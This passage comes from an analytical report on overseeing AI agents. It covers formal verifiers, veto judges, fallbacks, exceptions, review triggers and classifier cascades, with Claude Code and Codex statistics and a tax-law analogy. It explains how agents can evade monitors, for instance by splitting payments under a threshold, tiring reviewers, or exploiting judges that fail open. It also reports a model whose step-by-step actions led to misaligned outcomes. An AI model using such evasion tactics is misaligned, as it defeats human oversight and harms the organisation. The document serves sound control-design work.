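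Sapien is veto-only when the judge checks semantic predicates, but not earlier, when a language model writes the policy and so decides what is permitted. Tiffany and colleagues protect the policy writer by showing it only the user's request and the tools' documentation, which keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or a web page. It can still write a loose policy. On Toolathlon, 16% of the attacks that remained possible were possible because the policy was less precise than Sapien's language allowed, for instance naming a directory where it could have named a single file.

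The writer sometimes grants permissions during a task, too. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, nobody can write the full policy in advance. Sapien leaves a hole in the policy and has the model fill it after the agent fetches the list. An attacker who can edit the list can then influence what the policy permits. The formal claim is that every action satisfies a policy that a language model wrote, which is much weaker than a claim that every action satisfies constraints the user has reviewed.

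Tiffany and colleagues also state that Sapien provides safety but not liveness. In computer science, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually does. If the agent abandons its task because of a hidden instruction, it makes no forbidden call, so Sapien does not intervene.

### What forbidding can achieve

This limit applies to every mechanism that can only halt a program. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to violate a policy, and shows that they can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes a single run, so the policy must be a condition on individual runs. It has no information about later steps, so it must stop a run that has already broken the policy even if those steps would have corrected the violation. It must also stop a bad run at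 some definite point, so every violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps.

A ban on sending messages after reading a certain file meets all these conditions. A ban on revealing a confidential merger through the timing of payments does not, because whether the dates reveal anything depends on what they would have been without the merger. A promise that every customer who pays will eventually receive a service also fails, because a seller who has not delivered yet could still do so later. Once the customer has paid, Schneider's monitor can block everything the seller does except delivery, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

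Ruling out more of an agent's runs never breaks a safety property, and monitors that work side by side enforce all their policies at once. A judge that can halt the agent is another monitor, but with an unwritten policy. So if the formal constraint is a safety property, the argument for joint approval applies to whole runs as well as single transfers.

Blocking one action and letting the agent continue can violate a safety property that halting the agent would preserve. A halted run is the beginning of a run that the verifier approved, and if a run satisfies a safety property, so does every beginning of that run. A run with an action missing from the middle may not be the beginning of any approved run. Suppose the agent must pay withholding tax before it pays each foreign invoice, and engineers have proved that it always does. If the judge blocks the tax payment and the agent carries on,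 paying the invoice breaks the constraint. The engineers can prevent this by having the verifier check each payment against the payments actually made.

That solution fails for the earlier same-day constraint, which allows the two payments in either order. This is also a safety property, because any violation is evident by midnight. But once the invoice payment has gone out, no later refusal can make up for a blocked tax payment. Schneider gives a similar example, a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource, and points out that a monitor cannot stop time by stopping the program.

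In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied what monitors could achieve if they could do more than halt a program. Truncation automata can only halt it. Suppression automata can also drop single actions, insertion automata can halt the program or add actions, and edit automata can do all three. A good monitor must let through only what obeys the policy and preserve the meaning of runs that already obey it.

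The extra powers are useless if the program can attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor has to pass on each action of a compliant run before it sees the next. Under those conditions, all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties. If the monitor changes a run that is in violation so far, it can't undo the change if the program's later actions make the run compliant.

An edit automaton can enforce much more if it may delay actions. It can then hold actions back until the sequence so far is acceptable, which lets it enforce any property of finite runs that a program can check. For example, if a customer who takes apples from a market must pay for them, the automaton holds back the taking until the customer pays and then releases both actions together.

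The company could do the same with a foreign invoice and its tax. The agent would queue both payments, the judge would review them together, and the bank would execute both or neither, so a refusal could not leave one paid without the other. This works only if the bank treats the pair as one instruction. It would not work for an agent that needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues also note that a monitor cannot create some actions, for example because they need a secret key.

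A judge can therefore safely do more than forbid, as long as the verifier has the last check. It could reduce a payment, reorder two payments or propose a new one, and the formal claim would hold by the same proof, with the edited payment in place of x. Sankar and colleagues automated this kind of correction without a judge. If an account has used 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent asks for 70 more, their search can propose 40 and prove that the policy allows it, provided the task can accept a smaller amount. The search found proved repairs for 88 of the 252 recorded refusals caused by a call's arguments. It has not yet run as part of the live system.

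### When stopping does harm

The main objection to a veto-only judge is that stopping is not always safe. A car that brakes in the fast lane because a judge rejected its next maneuver may cause a crash. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customers' records split between two systems, neither of which works. Joint approval preserves the formal claim in these cases only if the constraint permits a car stopped in the fast lane or a half-moved database, which a sensible constraint would not.

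The usual reply is to replace stopping with a fallback, a simple, verified procedure that takes over when the verifier or the judge refuses. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture of the computer scientist Lui Sha. It runs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify alongside a simple one that engineers can. The architecture rejects any command from the complex controller that might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable. It allows all other commands.

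In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have verified a slow sorting method but not a fast one. They let the fast method run first, but it may only rearrange the items, not add, change or delete any. They then check whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast method takes too long, the slow method sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever replaces the fast method, even a person sorting by hand.

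Sha also describes the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. While the main controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Confidence in the secondary controller comes largely from more than 25 years of use, so the 777 is an example of the architecture but not of a formally proved fallback.

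With a fallback, the verifier must check both that an action is acceptable in itself and that it leaves the fallback able to work. A self-driving car may change lanes only if it could still pull over safely afterwards, and an agent may take the next step in moving a database only if it could still restore the original. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes this condition precise. It calls whatever proposes the actions a generator. At each step, the verifier outputs a set of actions that it certifies as safe and as preserving the fallback. The system executes the generator's proposal if it is in the set and otherwise switches to the fallback.

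The probability of a violation is provably at most the chance that the design-time proof of the fallback does not hold, plus the sum over all steps of the bound on the chance that the certified set contains a bad action. The bound is the same for every generator, even one that an adversary swaps in halfway through, provided no action can bypass the verifier. It also covers a judge that can only veto, because a veto activates the fallback just as a proposal outside the certified set does. The bound therefore holds no matter how often or how foolishly the judge refuses.

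The judge therefore cannot veto the fallback itself, because a second refusal would leave the system with nothing safe to do. But the conditional claim applies only to actions the judge has accepted, so it does not cover residual harm from the fallback. A car that pulls over may comply with every formal constraint and still delay a passenger who is having a heart attack. So people have to consider in advance what harm the fallback could do, and in what circumstances.

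Fallbacks are easiest to design where engineers understand the physics. *GURU* (2026) applies Simplex to a hierarchy of learned agents for engineering and operations. Validated tools such as orbit propagators and collision-avoidance algorithms serve as the verified tier, and a rules engine decides between them and the agents. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting Simplex to language agents a non-trivial, open question, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and breaches of protocol rather than broken hardware. The invoice agent can simply hold the payment and alert a manager, which would usually cost the company no more than a late fee. An agent halfway through negotiating a contract may have no such safe action to fall back on.

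### Exceptions and amendments

Some emergencies call for an action that the verifier forbids. Suppose a flood hits the company's warehouse on a Saturday, and a firm not on the approved list can deliver pumps that day for $25,000. The transfer breaks two constraints, but if it is held, the flood will ruin the stock. Nobody considered floods when writing the constraints, which is the kind of gap Hart described.

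A refusal can also be wrong because the verifier is incomplete or its world model is mistaken. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings, and the crews could not regain control. That software issued commands, but a verifier with the same bad data could refuse the one maneuver that would save an aircraft. These are serious arguments for letting a person overrule the verifier.

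However, an unlimited power to overrule brings back the override rule and its dependence on the judge. An attacker also knows what to fake. The fraudster who wants $40,000 only has to add that the matter is urgent, and the judge then has to decide under time pressure, when mistakes are most likely.

The company could instead amend the specification by raising the limit or adding the pump supplier to the list. An amendment also relies on fallible human judgment, but people can take their time over it, others can review it, and the verifier can check the agent against the new constraints before they take effect. That process takes time, which is a problem during a flood on a Saturday. A hasty amendment can also stay in force after the emergency. If a manager raises the limit to $25,000 and forgets to lower it, the agent can make other payments of that size for months.

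A third option is to specify the exceptions in advance. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) does this with a monitor that tracks how far an agent can trust its data and who may see it. When a call fails one of these checks, an authority, which may be a fixed rule, a person or a language model, can grant an exception. It can act only within a mandate that the system's operators declared beforehand, such as which recipients it may approve. Each ruling is logged, applies to one exact call and gives the agent no authority for later ones. The paper proves that even an attacker who controls everything the agent reads cannot get a failing call through unless the mandates allow an exception to every requirement the call fails. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, a 2025 governance framework, similarly calls for time-limited,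 pre-approved exceptions that leave an audit trail.

The effect on the guarantee is easy to state. Let E(x) mean that x falls within the declared exceptions, which have to be precise enough for a program to check. The company uses the rule

R(x) ⇔ J(x) ∧ (V(x) ∨ E(x)).

It follows that R(x) ⇒ F(x) ∨ E(x) for every possible judge. This is joint approval again, with a looser formal constraint. By writing an exception with precise limits, the company therefore amends the constraint in advance and requires the judge to approve each use of the exception.

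For example, the company could allow emergency transfers to any recipient up to a total of $30,000 a month, outside the ordinary limits, which would cover the flood payment. The most that a corrupt judge and a compromised agent could send in one day would rise from $50,000 to $80,000. Over a year, the increase would be $360,000, which is small compared with the $12.5 million that the original constraints allow. But all of that $360,000 could go to unapproved recipients, who could receive nothing under the original constraints. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the company expects such emergencies and how much it trusts the judge.

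An unforeseen emergency may still fall outside E. A manager can then pay the supplier directly through the bank. The claim about the agent remains true because the agent did not make the payment, and it is clear that the manager did. This works when the company has access to the bank and enough time to act. In an aircraft or a car, a person may have to take over within seconds, so the design needs a manual mode, and the guarantee must explicitly exclude periods when that mode is on. Afterwards, the engineers can decide whether the same emergency is likely to happen again and, if so, add it to E.

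## When should the judge be called?

Under joint approval, the judge looks at everything the verifier accepts. Few organizations can afford that, so most designs add a trigger, a condition that determines which actions or sequences of actions go to the judge. Let T(x) mean that the trigger sends x to the judge. The rule becomes

R(x) ⇔ V(x) ∧ (¬T(x) ∨ J(x)).

The system now releases an action if the verifier accepts it and the judge either accepts it or is not called. The formal claim holds for any trigger, because R(x) still implies V(x). The conditional claim needs a second assumption, that the trigger fires on every harmful action the verifier accepts. If that assumption fails, some harm gets through even if the judge never makes a mistake.

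A trigger's coverage is the share of residual harms that reach the judge. If coverage is 60% and the judge misses one harm in ten, the backstop stops 54% of those harms, and a perfect judge would only raise that to 60%. Coverage depends on which actions the trigger selects as well as how many, so a trigger that sends 1% of actions to the judge could cover every harm, while one that sends 99% could cover none.

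The table shows what different triggers would do with the $49,500 bill that the invoice agent split into five transfers of $9,900.

| Trigger | The company's version | Does the split reach the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | All transfers | Yes |
| Undecided cases | Transfers the verifier can neither prove compliant nor prove in breach | No, because the verifier accepts all five |
| Listed classes | The first payment to any supplier | No, because the company has paid this supplier before |
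| Nearness to a threshold | Transfers over $9,000 | Yes, but six transfers of $8,250 would not |
| Pattern across steps | More than $10,000 to one supplier in a week | Yes, from the second transfer on |
| Random sample | 2% of transfers | There is about a 10% chance that at least one transfer does |
| Review after the fact | A monthly check of the bank statement | Yes, but the money has gone |

### Reviewing everything

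Reviewing every transfer covers any harm visible in a single transfer, and leaves no unreviewed category where bad behavior could continue. If the judge is a model, this review adds delay and uses computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives OpenAI's estimate that its continuous monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needs of the work it monitors.

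If the judge is a person, each review takes attention, and reviewing everything may reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first but, after a certain number of reviews, becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. A program scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and used the scores to choose which ones to send to this reviewer. When the reviewer's reliability began to fall after 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if the program sent every action, but only 42% did if it sent the riskiest 64%.

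The direction of this result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan points out, so it doesn't show how quickly real reviewers tire. It does suggest that an attacker could wear the reviewer out with harmless requests before sending the harmful one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. This is some evidence that people approve out of habit, although most of those prompts probably concern safe commands.

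### Triggers that a program can check

An incomplete verifier sometimes can't prove either that an action complies or that it doesn't. Sending those cases to the judge does little about residual harms, which need not cluster where a constraint is hard to decide. Under joint approval, the review would also be pointless, because the judge can't overturn the verifier's refusal. Calling the judge in these cases makes sense only if it may override the verifier, and the formal claim then depends on the judge. An optimizer would also gain from proposing actions too complicated to verify whenever the judge is easier to satisfy than the verifier.

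Calling the judge for a list of action types is more common and takes less computation. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that go to a reviewing model, which include commands that have to run outside the sandbox, blocked network connections and edits outside the permitted folders. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

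This trigger sends about 7% of actions to the reviewer, but its coverage depends on how much harm an agent can do without leaving the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act inside the sandbox in ways the reviewer never sees. Users can also weaken the trigger by exempting commands from review. A Python program can do almost anything, yet a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had exempted every command that begins with "python".

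Thresholds are the clearest example of how agents adapt to a trigger. A trigger at $9,000 catches the $9,900 transfers, which look suspicious because they are just under the limit. But an agent that learns where the trigger is can send six transfers of $8,250 instead. So can an agent trained to get payments out quickly, even if nobody tells it about the trigger. If the company lowers the trigger to $8,000, the agent can send seven transfers of about $7,070. The company added the trigger to catch what slipped past a precise boundary, but transfers can slip past the trigger in the same way because it is also a precise boundary.

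A weekly total for each supplier is harder to get around, because it catches a payment split into parts of any size within the week. Like a limit of one transfer per supplier per day, it also catches payments for honest deliveries and misses payments spread over a longer period or several companies, but here a false alarm only leads to a review.

The trigger for calling the judge can also be left without a precise definition. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposed design for software built around AI agents, includes both precise and imprecise triggers. The application's specification can require review for predefined actions, and a coordinating program can also request it because of "unusual behavior or accumulating cost". A program can compare cost with a limit, but deciding what counts as unusual takes judgment, so the company would need another judge to decide when to call the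 first one.

### A cheap judge in front of an expensive one

That seems to start a regress, since the additional judge would need a trigger too. A filter that runs on every action needs no trigger, which ends the regress, but it has to use little compute. The filter can be less accurate than the main judge because the main judge can clear harmless actions that the filter flags. But a harmful action that the filter passes gets no further review, so engineers set the filter to flag too much.

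*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such cascades to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which discarded most candidates with a simple test and used more computation only on the ambiguous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a cascade that screens chatbot conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. In one version, the first classifier examines every exchange and passes about 10% to the second, which needs about three times as much computation per exchange. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore uses as much computation as running the second classifier on 33, and the second stage adds another 10. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the total, but the cascade uses less than half the computation of running the second classifier on everything.

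A cascade can't catch cases that its filter misses. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested lightweight filters for a system that finds overlays on web pages. Halving the traffic to the main model lost roughly a third of the overlays, while keeping nearly all of them meant forwarding almost everything, which saved very little.

A backstop exists largely for harms that nobody anticipated, but a filter trained on known harms may be weakest against these. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested a cascade in which a first stage that used little compute forwarded the most suspicious 20% of web traffic to a stronger model. On a family of attacks kept out of the training data, the stronger model alone escalated 99%. The cascade escalated 79% when its first stage was a small language model, and only 19% when it was a simpler model of short runs of text. With a fixed set of rules as the first stage, the cascade escalated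 at least 89% of every family kept out of training, but only 73% of recent real-world attacks, against 98% for the stronger model alone.

One remedy is to make it harder for the filter to clear a case. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a screen for attacks and faults in water networks. In one version, the fast model can settle a case only if both it and a separate method classify the case as benign. Every other case goes to a slower reviewer.

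### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode combines several of these triggers. In this mode, a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. The classifier works behind deterministic rules, not a proof about a world model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and Anthropic's *Permission modes*, each proposed action goes through three steps until one of them settles it:

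1. Fixed rules come first. Deny rules block an action, allow rules let it run, and ask rules prompt the user.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project run without review, apart from edits to certain protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

Users' own allow rules can reduce coverage because matching commands skip the classifier. Auto mode therefore ignores any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, since it would exempt the commands most able to cause damage. Narrow rules, such as one that lets the agent run the project's tests, still apply. Even a narrow rule can permit something its author did not foresee, so an optional setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands. This setting "trades latency for coverage",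 according to Anthropic's configuration guide.

The exemption for edits inside the project depends on later review. Version control lets people inspect and undo each edit, but this protects them only if somebody looks. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that actions the classifier doesn't check raised the overall miss rate.

The classifier is itself a two-stage cascade. The first stage is told to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. Any action it clears runs immediately. If it flags an action, a second stage examines the same material and reasons before deciding. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

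In Anthropic's tests, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of a sample of 10,000 real actions. It missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The second stage clears most of the wrongly flagged actions, and the two stages together wrongly refused 0.4% of the 10,000 actions and missed 17% of the 52. Improving the second stage could not bring that miss rate below 6.6%, because the second stage never sees the actions the first stage misses. The 6.6% is a rough figure, since it represents only three or four actions.

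The classifier applies a written policy with two levels of prohibition. A user can lift a soft denial by asking for the exact action. By August 2026 Anthropic had added hard denials, which apply even if the user asks for the action. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to outside parties. Anyone who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Both levels are ordinary-language instructions that a model interprets, so even a hard denial works only if the classifier recognizes the case. The deny rules in the first step apply regardless of what the classifier decides, but they cover only what a program can match.

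After a denial, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach, which also gives it another chance to get something harmful accepted. Auto mode therefore goes back to asking the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total, so the classifier's denials determine when a human judge is called. At a false-refusal rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would reach 20 denials only after about 5,000 actions on average. Codex similarly interrupts the agent's current turn after three consecutive denials or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI.

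These limits work only if there is someone to call. Anthropic's engineers first designed auto mode to end an unattended run that reached the limit. The current documentation describes a weaker response, in which Anthropic blocks the action but lets the agent keep working.

### One transfer or the whole day

Sending every action to the judge does not guarantee full coverage if the judge sees the actions one at a time. With the split bill, H(x) is false when x is any one of the five transfers and true when x is the whole day's transfers. The unit of judgment, meaning what the judge accepts or refuses in one decision, has to be large enough to include the whole harm. Here, it should include all the day's transfers to that supplier and the bills they pay.

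A larger unit gives the judge more to read and may also delay the work. If the company sends the judge each transfer as it arises, along with the history so far, the judge might notice the split at the third transfer, after $19,800 has been paid. If the company holds all transfers until the evening, the judge can stop the whole split, but every honest supplier also has to wait. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends having a judge examine a live record of the agent's steps only when no single document contains the evidence, for example when a series of permitted actions may together have bypassed a control.

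OpenAI began judging whole sequences of actions after problems with an internal model that works alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which each step could look acceptable although the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews its entire course of work. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and everything they missed was of low severity. However, a monitor that reviews one session at a time could miss harm spread over several.

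Context helps even with a single question and answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks on the user's question and the chatbot's answer with one classifier that reads the answer in light of the question. Paid testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, though the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

The judge also needs the facts that connect one step to another. Auto mode's classifier doesn't see the output of the agent's tools, because a web page or file could contain text meant to mislead it. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models explicit rules about which computing jobs an agent was allowed to cancel. The models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they saw the agent's commands but not the outputs, because a command may identify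 a job only by number, without naming its owner. They missed 4% when they could also read the earlier outputs.

Even a judge that detects a pattern may have no way to report it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that judged a deployed transaction agent. In most rounds, the judge detected defects that developed over several turns of a conversation. But its scoring form had no category for them, and the program that decided what to escalate did not use the form. That program surfaced none of 220 such defects.

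### Random samples and later review

A random sample has no boundary for an agent to learn. If the company reviews 2% of transfers and picks them only after the agent has proposed them, the agent can't lower a transfer's chance of review by changing its amount or date. But a serious harm that happens once will probably get through, because most transfers aren't reviewed.

Random samples are more useful for measuring other triggers. To learn what the weekly total misses, the company has to review some of the transfers that did not set it off. This is slow when harms are rare. If one in 1,000 of those transfers is harmful, a sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including any harmful ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a model rate every case and experts rate a carefully chosen subset, then combining the ratings statistically to get more from a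 limited number of expert reviews. The paper also shows how to calculate the number of expert ratings needed.

Review after the fact can draw on the best evidence. By the end of the month the company has its bank statement and any complaints from suppliers, and it can examine a whole series of payments without delaying any of them. Tax authorities do much the same when they apply a purpose test to a completed arrangement. But later review cannot prevent the harm, so it suits losses that the company can recover or afford. It also has little influence on an agent whose training rewards each payment as soon as it goes out.

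Somebody also has to start the review, even when no error message appears. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline-booking agent whose tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that broke the airline's policy. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. A review that began only after a reported error would have missed all of those cases.

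### When no verdict arrives

A judge may time out, crash or return an answer the system cannot read. A system fails open if it then lets the action through, and fails closed if it blocks the action.

Reddy and colleagues placed four small programs, called gates, in front of the airline's tools to check each proposed change against a fixed policy rule, such as which reservations a customer may cancel. The gates raised the share of tasks the agent completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. Reddy and colleagues chose to make the gates fail open, which means that if one crashes, the system records the error and lets the change proceed. This keeps bugs in the gates from blocking legitimate work, but the gates are guaranteed to stop known violations only while they run without errors.

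The gates are deterministic rules, but the same choice arises with a judge. In the rule at the start of this section, failing open treats a missing verdict as if J(x) were true, and failing closed treats it as false. Failing open therefore breaks the conditional claim even if every verdict the judge gives is correct, because an optimizer would only have to find inputs the judge cannot process.

Claude Code's classifier fails closed, and Yang and colleagues found by accident that this can block many legitimate actions. They replaced the usual classifier model with a stronger one, which refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treated each refusal as a block. The number of forbidden actions it let through fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24 because the model had stopped giving verdicts, not because it judged better. On a separate set of tasks, the number of legitimate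 actions it blocked rose from 23 to 134 of 224.

If another judge is available, a missing verdict can trigger a call to it. In *HydroJEV*, a failed call to the fast screen always goes to the slower reviewer. Codex doesn't escalate this way, but it keeps timeouts separate from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. For the invoice agent, the sensible response is to hold the payment and send it to a manager. That works as long as failures are rare. If the judge goes down for a day and 200 payments arrive at once, the manager may start approving them without reading them.

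## What has tax law learned from putting a general rule behind precise ones?

A general anti-avoidance rule is tax law's version of a backstop. It lets a tax authority, supervised by the courts, cancel a tax advantage gained by following the letter of the precise rules while defeating their purpose. New Zealand has had such a rule for more than a century, Canada since 1988 and the UK since 2013. In the comparison with AI, the authority and the courts correspond to the judge, and a well-advised taxpayer corresponds to the optimizer. A tax code involves no proof about a world model, so this history is relevant to backing fixed rules with judgment but has no bearing on verification itself.

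### How the uncommon becomes common

The legal scholar David Weisbach argued for such rules in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). One of his examples is the "mixing bowl" partnership. Suppose Ann owns land and Ben owns a patent, and each paid $100,000 for an asset now worth $1 million. If they swap, US law taxes each of them on a $900,000 gain. But the law generally lets partners put property into a partnership and take property out without paying tax at the time, because taxing those steps would hinder ordinary businesses. Ann and Ben can therefore form a partnership, put in the land and the patent, and later each take out what the other put in. They have then swapped assets without owing tax yet. As with the five $9,900 transfers, each step is lawful and the problem is the combination.

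Congress responded with more precise rules that tax the partners if the partnership hands one partner's contribution to another within a fixed period, at first five years and later seven. Partners can still avoid the tax by waiting long enough, and those who separate early for honest reasons may have to pay it. A general rule would instead make the tax depend on whether the partnership was a real business or only a way to swap assets.

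In tax, a rule that mishandles a rare case gives people a reason to create more such cases, whereas in many other areas of law it does little harm. Someone drafting partnership rules might reasonably ignore mixing bowls because few people would form one for business reasons, but a rule that mishandles them gives people a tax reason to form more. Levmore (1999), in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, sums up Weisbach's point: "Slightly underinclusive rules become grotesquely so." A rule that undertaxes one deal in a thousand looks accurate when legislators test it against last year's deals, but next year's deals will include many more of that kind. The invoice company would have the same problem if it tested its $10,000 limit on old payment records, which would contain almost no split bills because nobody had a reason to split a bill before the limit existed.

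The difficulty is that taxpayers arrange their affairs after the government publishes its rules. They avoid the transactions that the rules overtax and seek out those that the rules undertax, so the errors don't cancel out. A general rule lets the government respond after it has seen the transaction. It usually works only in the government's favor, and Levmore reads Weisbach as hinting that such one-way rules deserve suspicion.

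Weisbach also warns against adding a general rule to precise rules that are already complex. Much of the benefit of a general rule is that legislators can keep the precise rules short, since they no longer have to anticipate every scheme. If they keep all the detailed provisions, taxpayers have to comply with those and also guess how an official will apply the general rule.

This advice needs qualifying for a verified system, because each constraint that engineers remove from the verifier also disappears from the formal claim, the part of the guarantee that doesn't depend on the judge. The invoice company should keep its daily limit of $50,000 however good its judge is. But it could reasonably drop a long list of constraints meant to define splitting, since the judge has to look for splitting anyway and each new definition gives the agent another boundary to work around.

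### One-way rules, safe harbors and hidden rules

Levmore doesn't share that suspicion of one-way rules and points out that they are common in everyday life. An airline may give away the seat of a passenger who reaches the gate less than fifteen minutes before departure, but it owes the passenger nothing if the plane is late. Nobody expects the two sides to value time equally. Similarly, some taxpayers would pay for the right to have their transactions taxed by substance when that suited them, but Levmore sees no reason to think the average taxpayer would accept the higher tax rates needed to fund it. The airline can also choose to let a late passenger board, just as a tax authority need not challenge every transaction it could.

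Passengers who arrive in time are certain of their seats, and those who arrive later may still get one. Levmore compares this to a safe harbor, in which the law promises favorable treatment to a precisely defined set of cases and leaves the rest open to argument. For example, when a company buys back its own shares, US law treats the transaction as a sale by the shareholder, rather than a dividend, if the shareholder's voting stake falls by more than 20% and ends below half. A shareholder who doesn't meet those thresholds can still argue that the payment was not really a dividend.

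Safe harbors also reduce excessive caution. In another of Levmore's examples, a driver faces a huge penalty at 56 miles per hour and none at 55. If the driver doesn't fully trust the speedometer, the sensible speed may be 45. People facing an unpredictable judge may likewise stay well short of the line and give up harmless actions. For the invoice agent, the company could promise that the judge will never question a payment that matches a single purchase order and a signed delivery note. Honest suppliers would then know how to get paid on time. But a safe harbor is a precise rule, so an optimizer could try to exploit it, in this case with a forged delivery note.

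Levmore's most original proposal is the "double blind" rule, whose exact content the government fixes in advance but reveals only later. A government might announce a lower tax rate for assets held longer than some period between three months and five years, then disclose the period after the tax year ends. Taxpayers couldn't time their sales to fall just past a cutoff they didn't know, and the government couldn't change the cutoff after seeing what they had done. Anyone who held an asset for more than five years would be sure of the lower rate.

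The company could use this idea for its review threshold. With a known threshold of $9,000, the agent can avoid review by sending six transfers of $8,250. The company could instead draw a secret threshold each morning, with every amount between $2,000 and $9,000 equally likely, and reveal it in the evening. Transfers of $8,250 would then go to the judge unless the threshold was above $8,250, so the chance of review would be about 89%. To be sure of avoiding review, the agent would have to send 25 transfers of $1,980. The judge would also have to review more honest payments than under the old threshold.

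Levmore is tentative about this and accepts that hiding rules may do more harm than good. If so, Levmore suggests, uncommon transactions becoming common may be less of a problem than Weisbach thinks, and taxpayers' adaptation is perhaps "annoying but not terribly inefficient". That may be true when the loss is some tax revenue, but it is less reassuring if each adaptation can cause serious harm.

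### How the UK's rule works

The UK deliberately chose a narrow rule. In 2010 the government asked the barrister Graham Aaronson to study whether the country needed a general rule against tax avoidance. His study group recommended one aimed only at abusive schemes, according to guidance from HMRC (2020), the UK tax authority. Parliament enacted the General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) in 2013. It covers income tax, corporation tax, inheritance tax and several others, but not VAT.

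The central test is whether an arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in all the circumstances. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) explains that these circumstances include whether the results fit the principles behind the legislation, whether the arrangement was meant to exploit a shortcoming in the legislation, and whether any steps were contrived or abnormal. Lawyers call this "double reasonableness" because a court that finds a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if another person could reasonably take the opposite view.

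In effect, the rule catches an arrangement only if every reasonable person would condemn it. Under this test, the company would pay the supplier who openly asks for one large bill to be divided into five, because one reasonable manager would accept the request even if another would not. The test produces few false refusals but more false acceptances. If the harm can't be undone, the company might want the reverse test, under which the judge refuses a payment if any reasonable person would object.

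The burden of proof also favours the taxpayer, since HMRC has to show that an arrangement is abusive. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the taxpayer wins. A judge that reviews an agent's payments before they go out could instead put the burden on the agent and hold any payment whose paperwork doesn't show that it is legitimate. That is acceptable when a mistaken refusal leads only to a late fee.

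According to the GAAR Advisory Panel's terms of reference (2018), HMRC can't give final notice that it will cancel a tax advantage until the panel has given an opinion. The chair appoints three members to consider each case. They assume that the arrangement was designed to save tax and decide only whether it was reasonable to enter into it and carry it out. The statute also lets them answer that they can't reach a view on the information available, as the panel notes in an opinion on loans to employees (GAAR Advisory Panel, 2020). A court must take the panel's opinion into account but may disagree with it.

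If the rule applies, HMRC makes a "just and reasonable" adjustment to the tax and doesn't have to undo the transaction. For example, a gift of shares can remain a gift while the giver pays the tax that the scheme was supposed to avoid. For arrangements entered into since September 15, 2016, the maximum penalty is 60% of that tax, according to Tax Adviser, so a scheme meant to save £100,000 could cost its user £60,000 on top of the tax.

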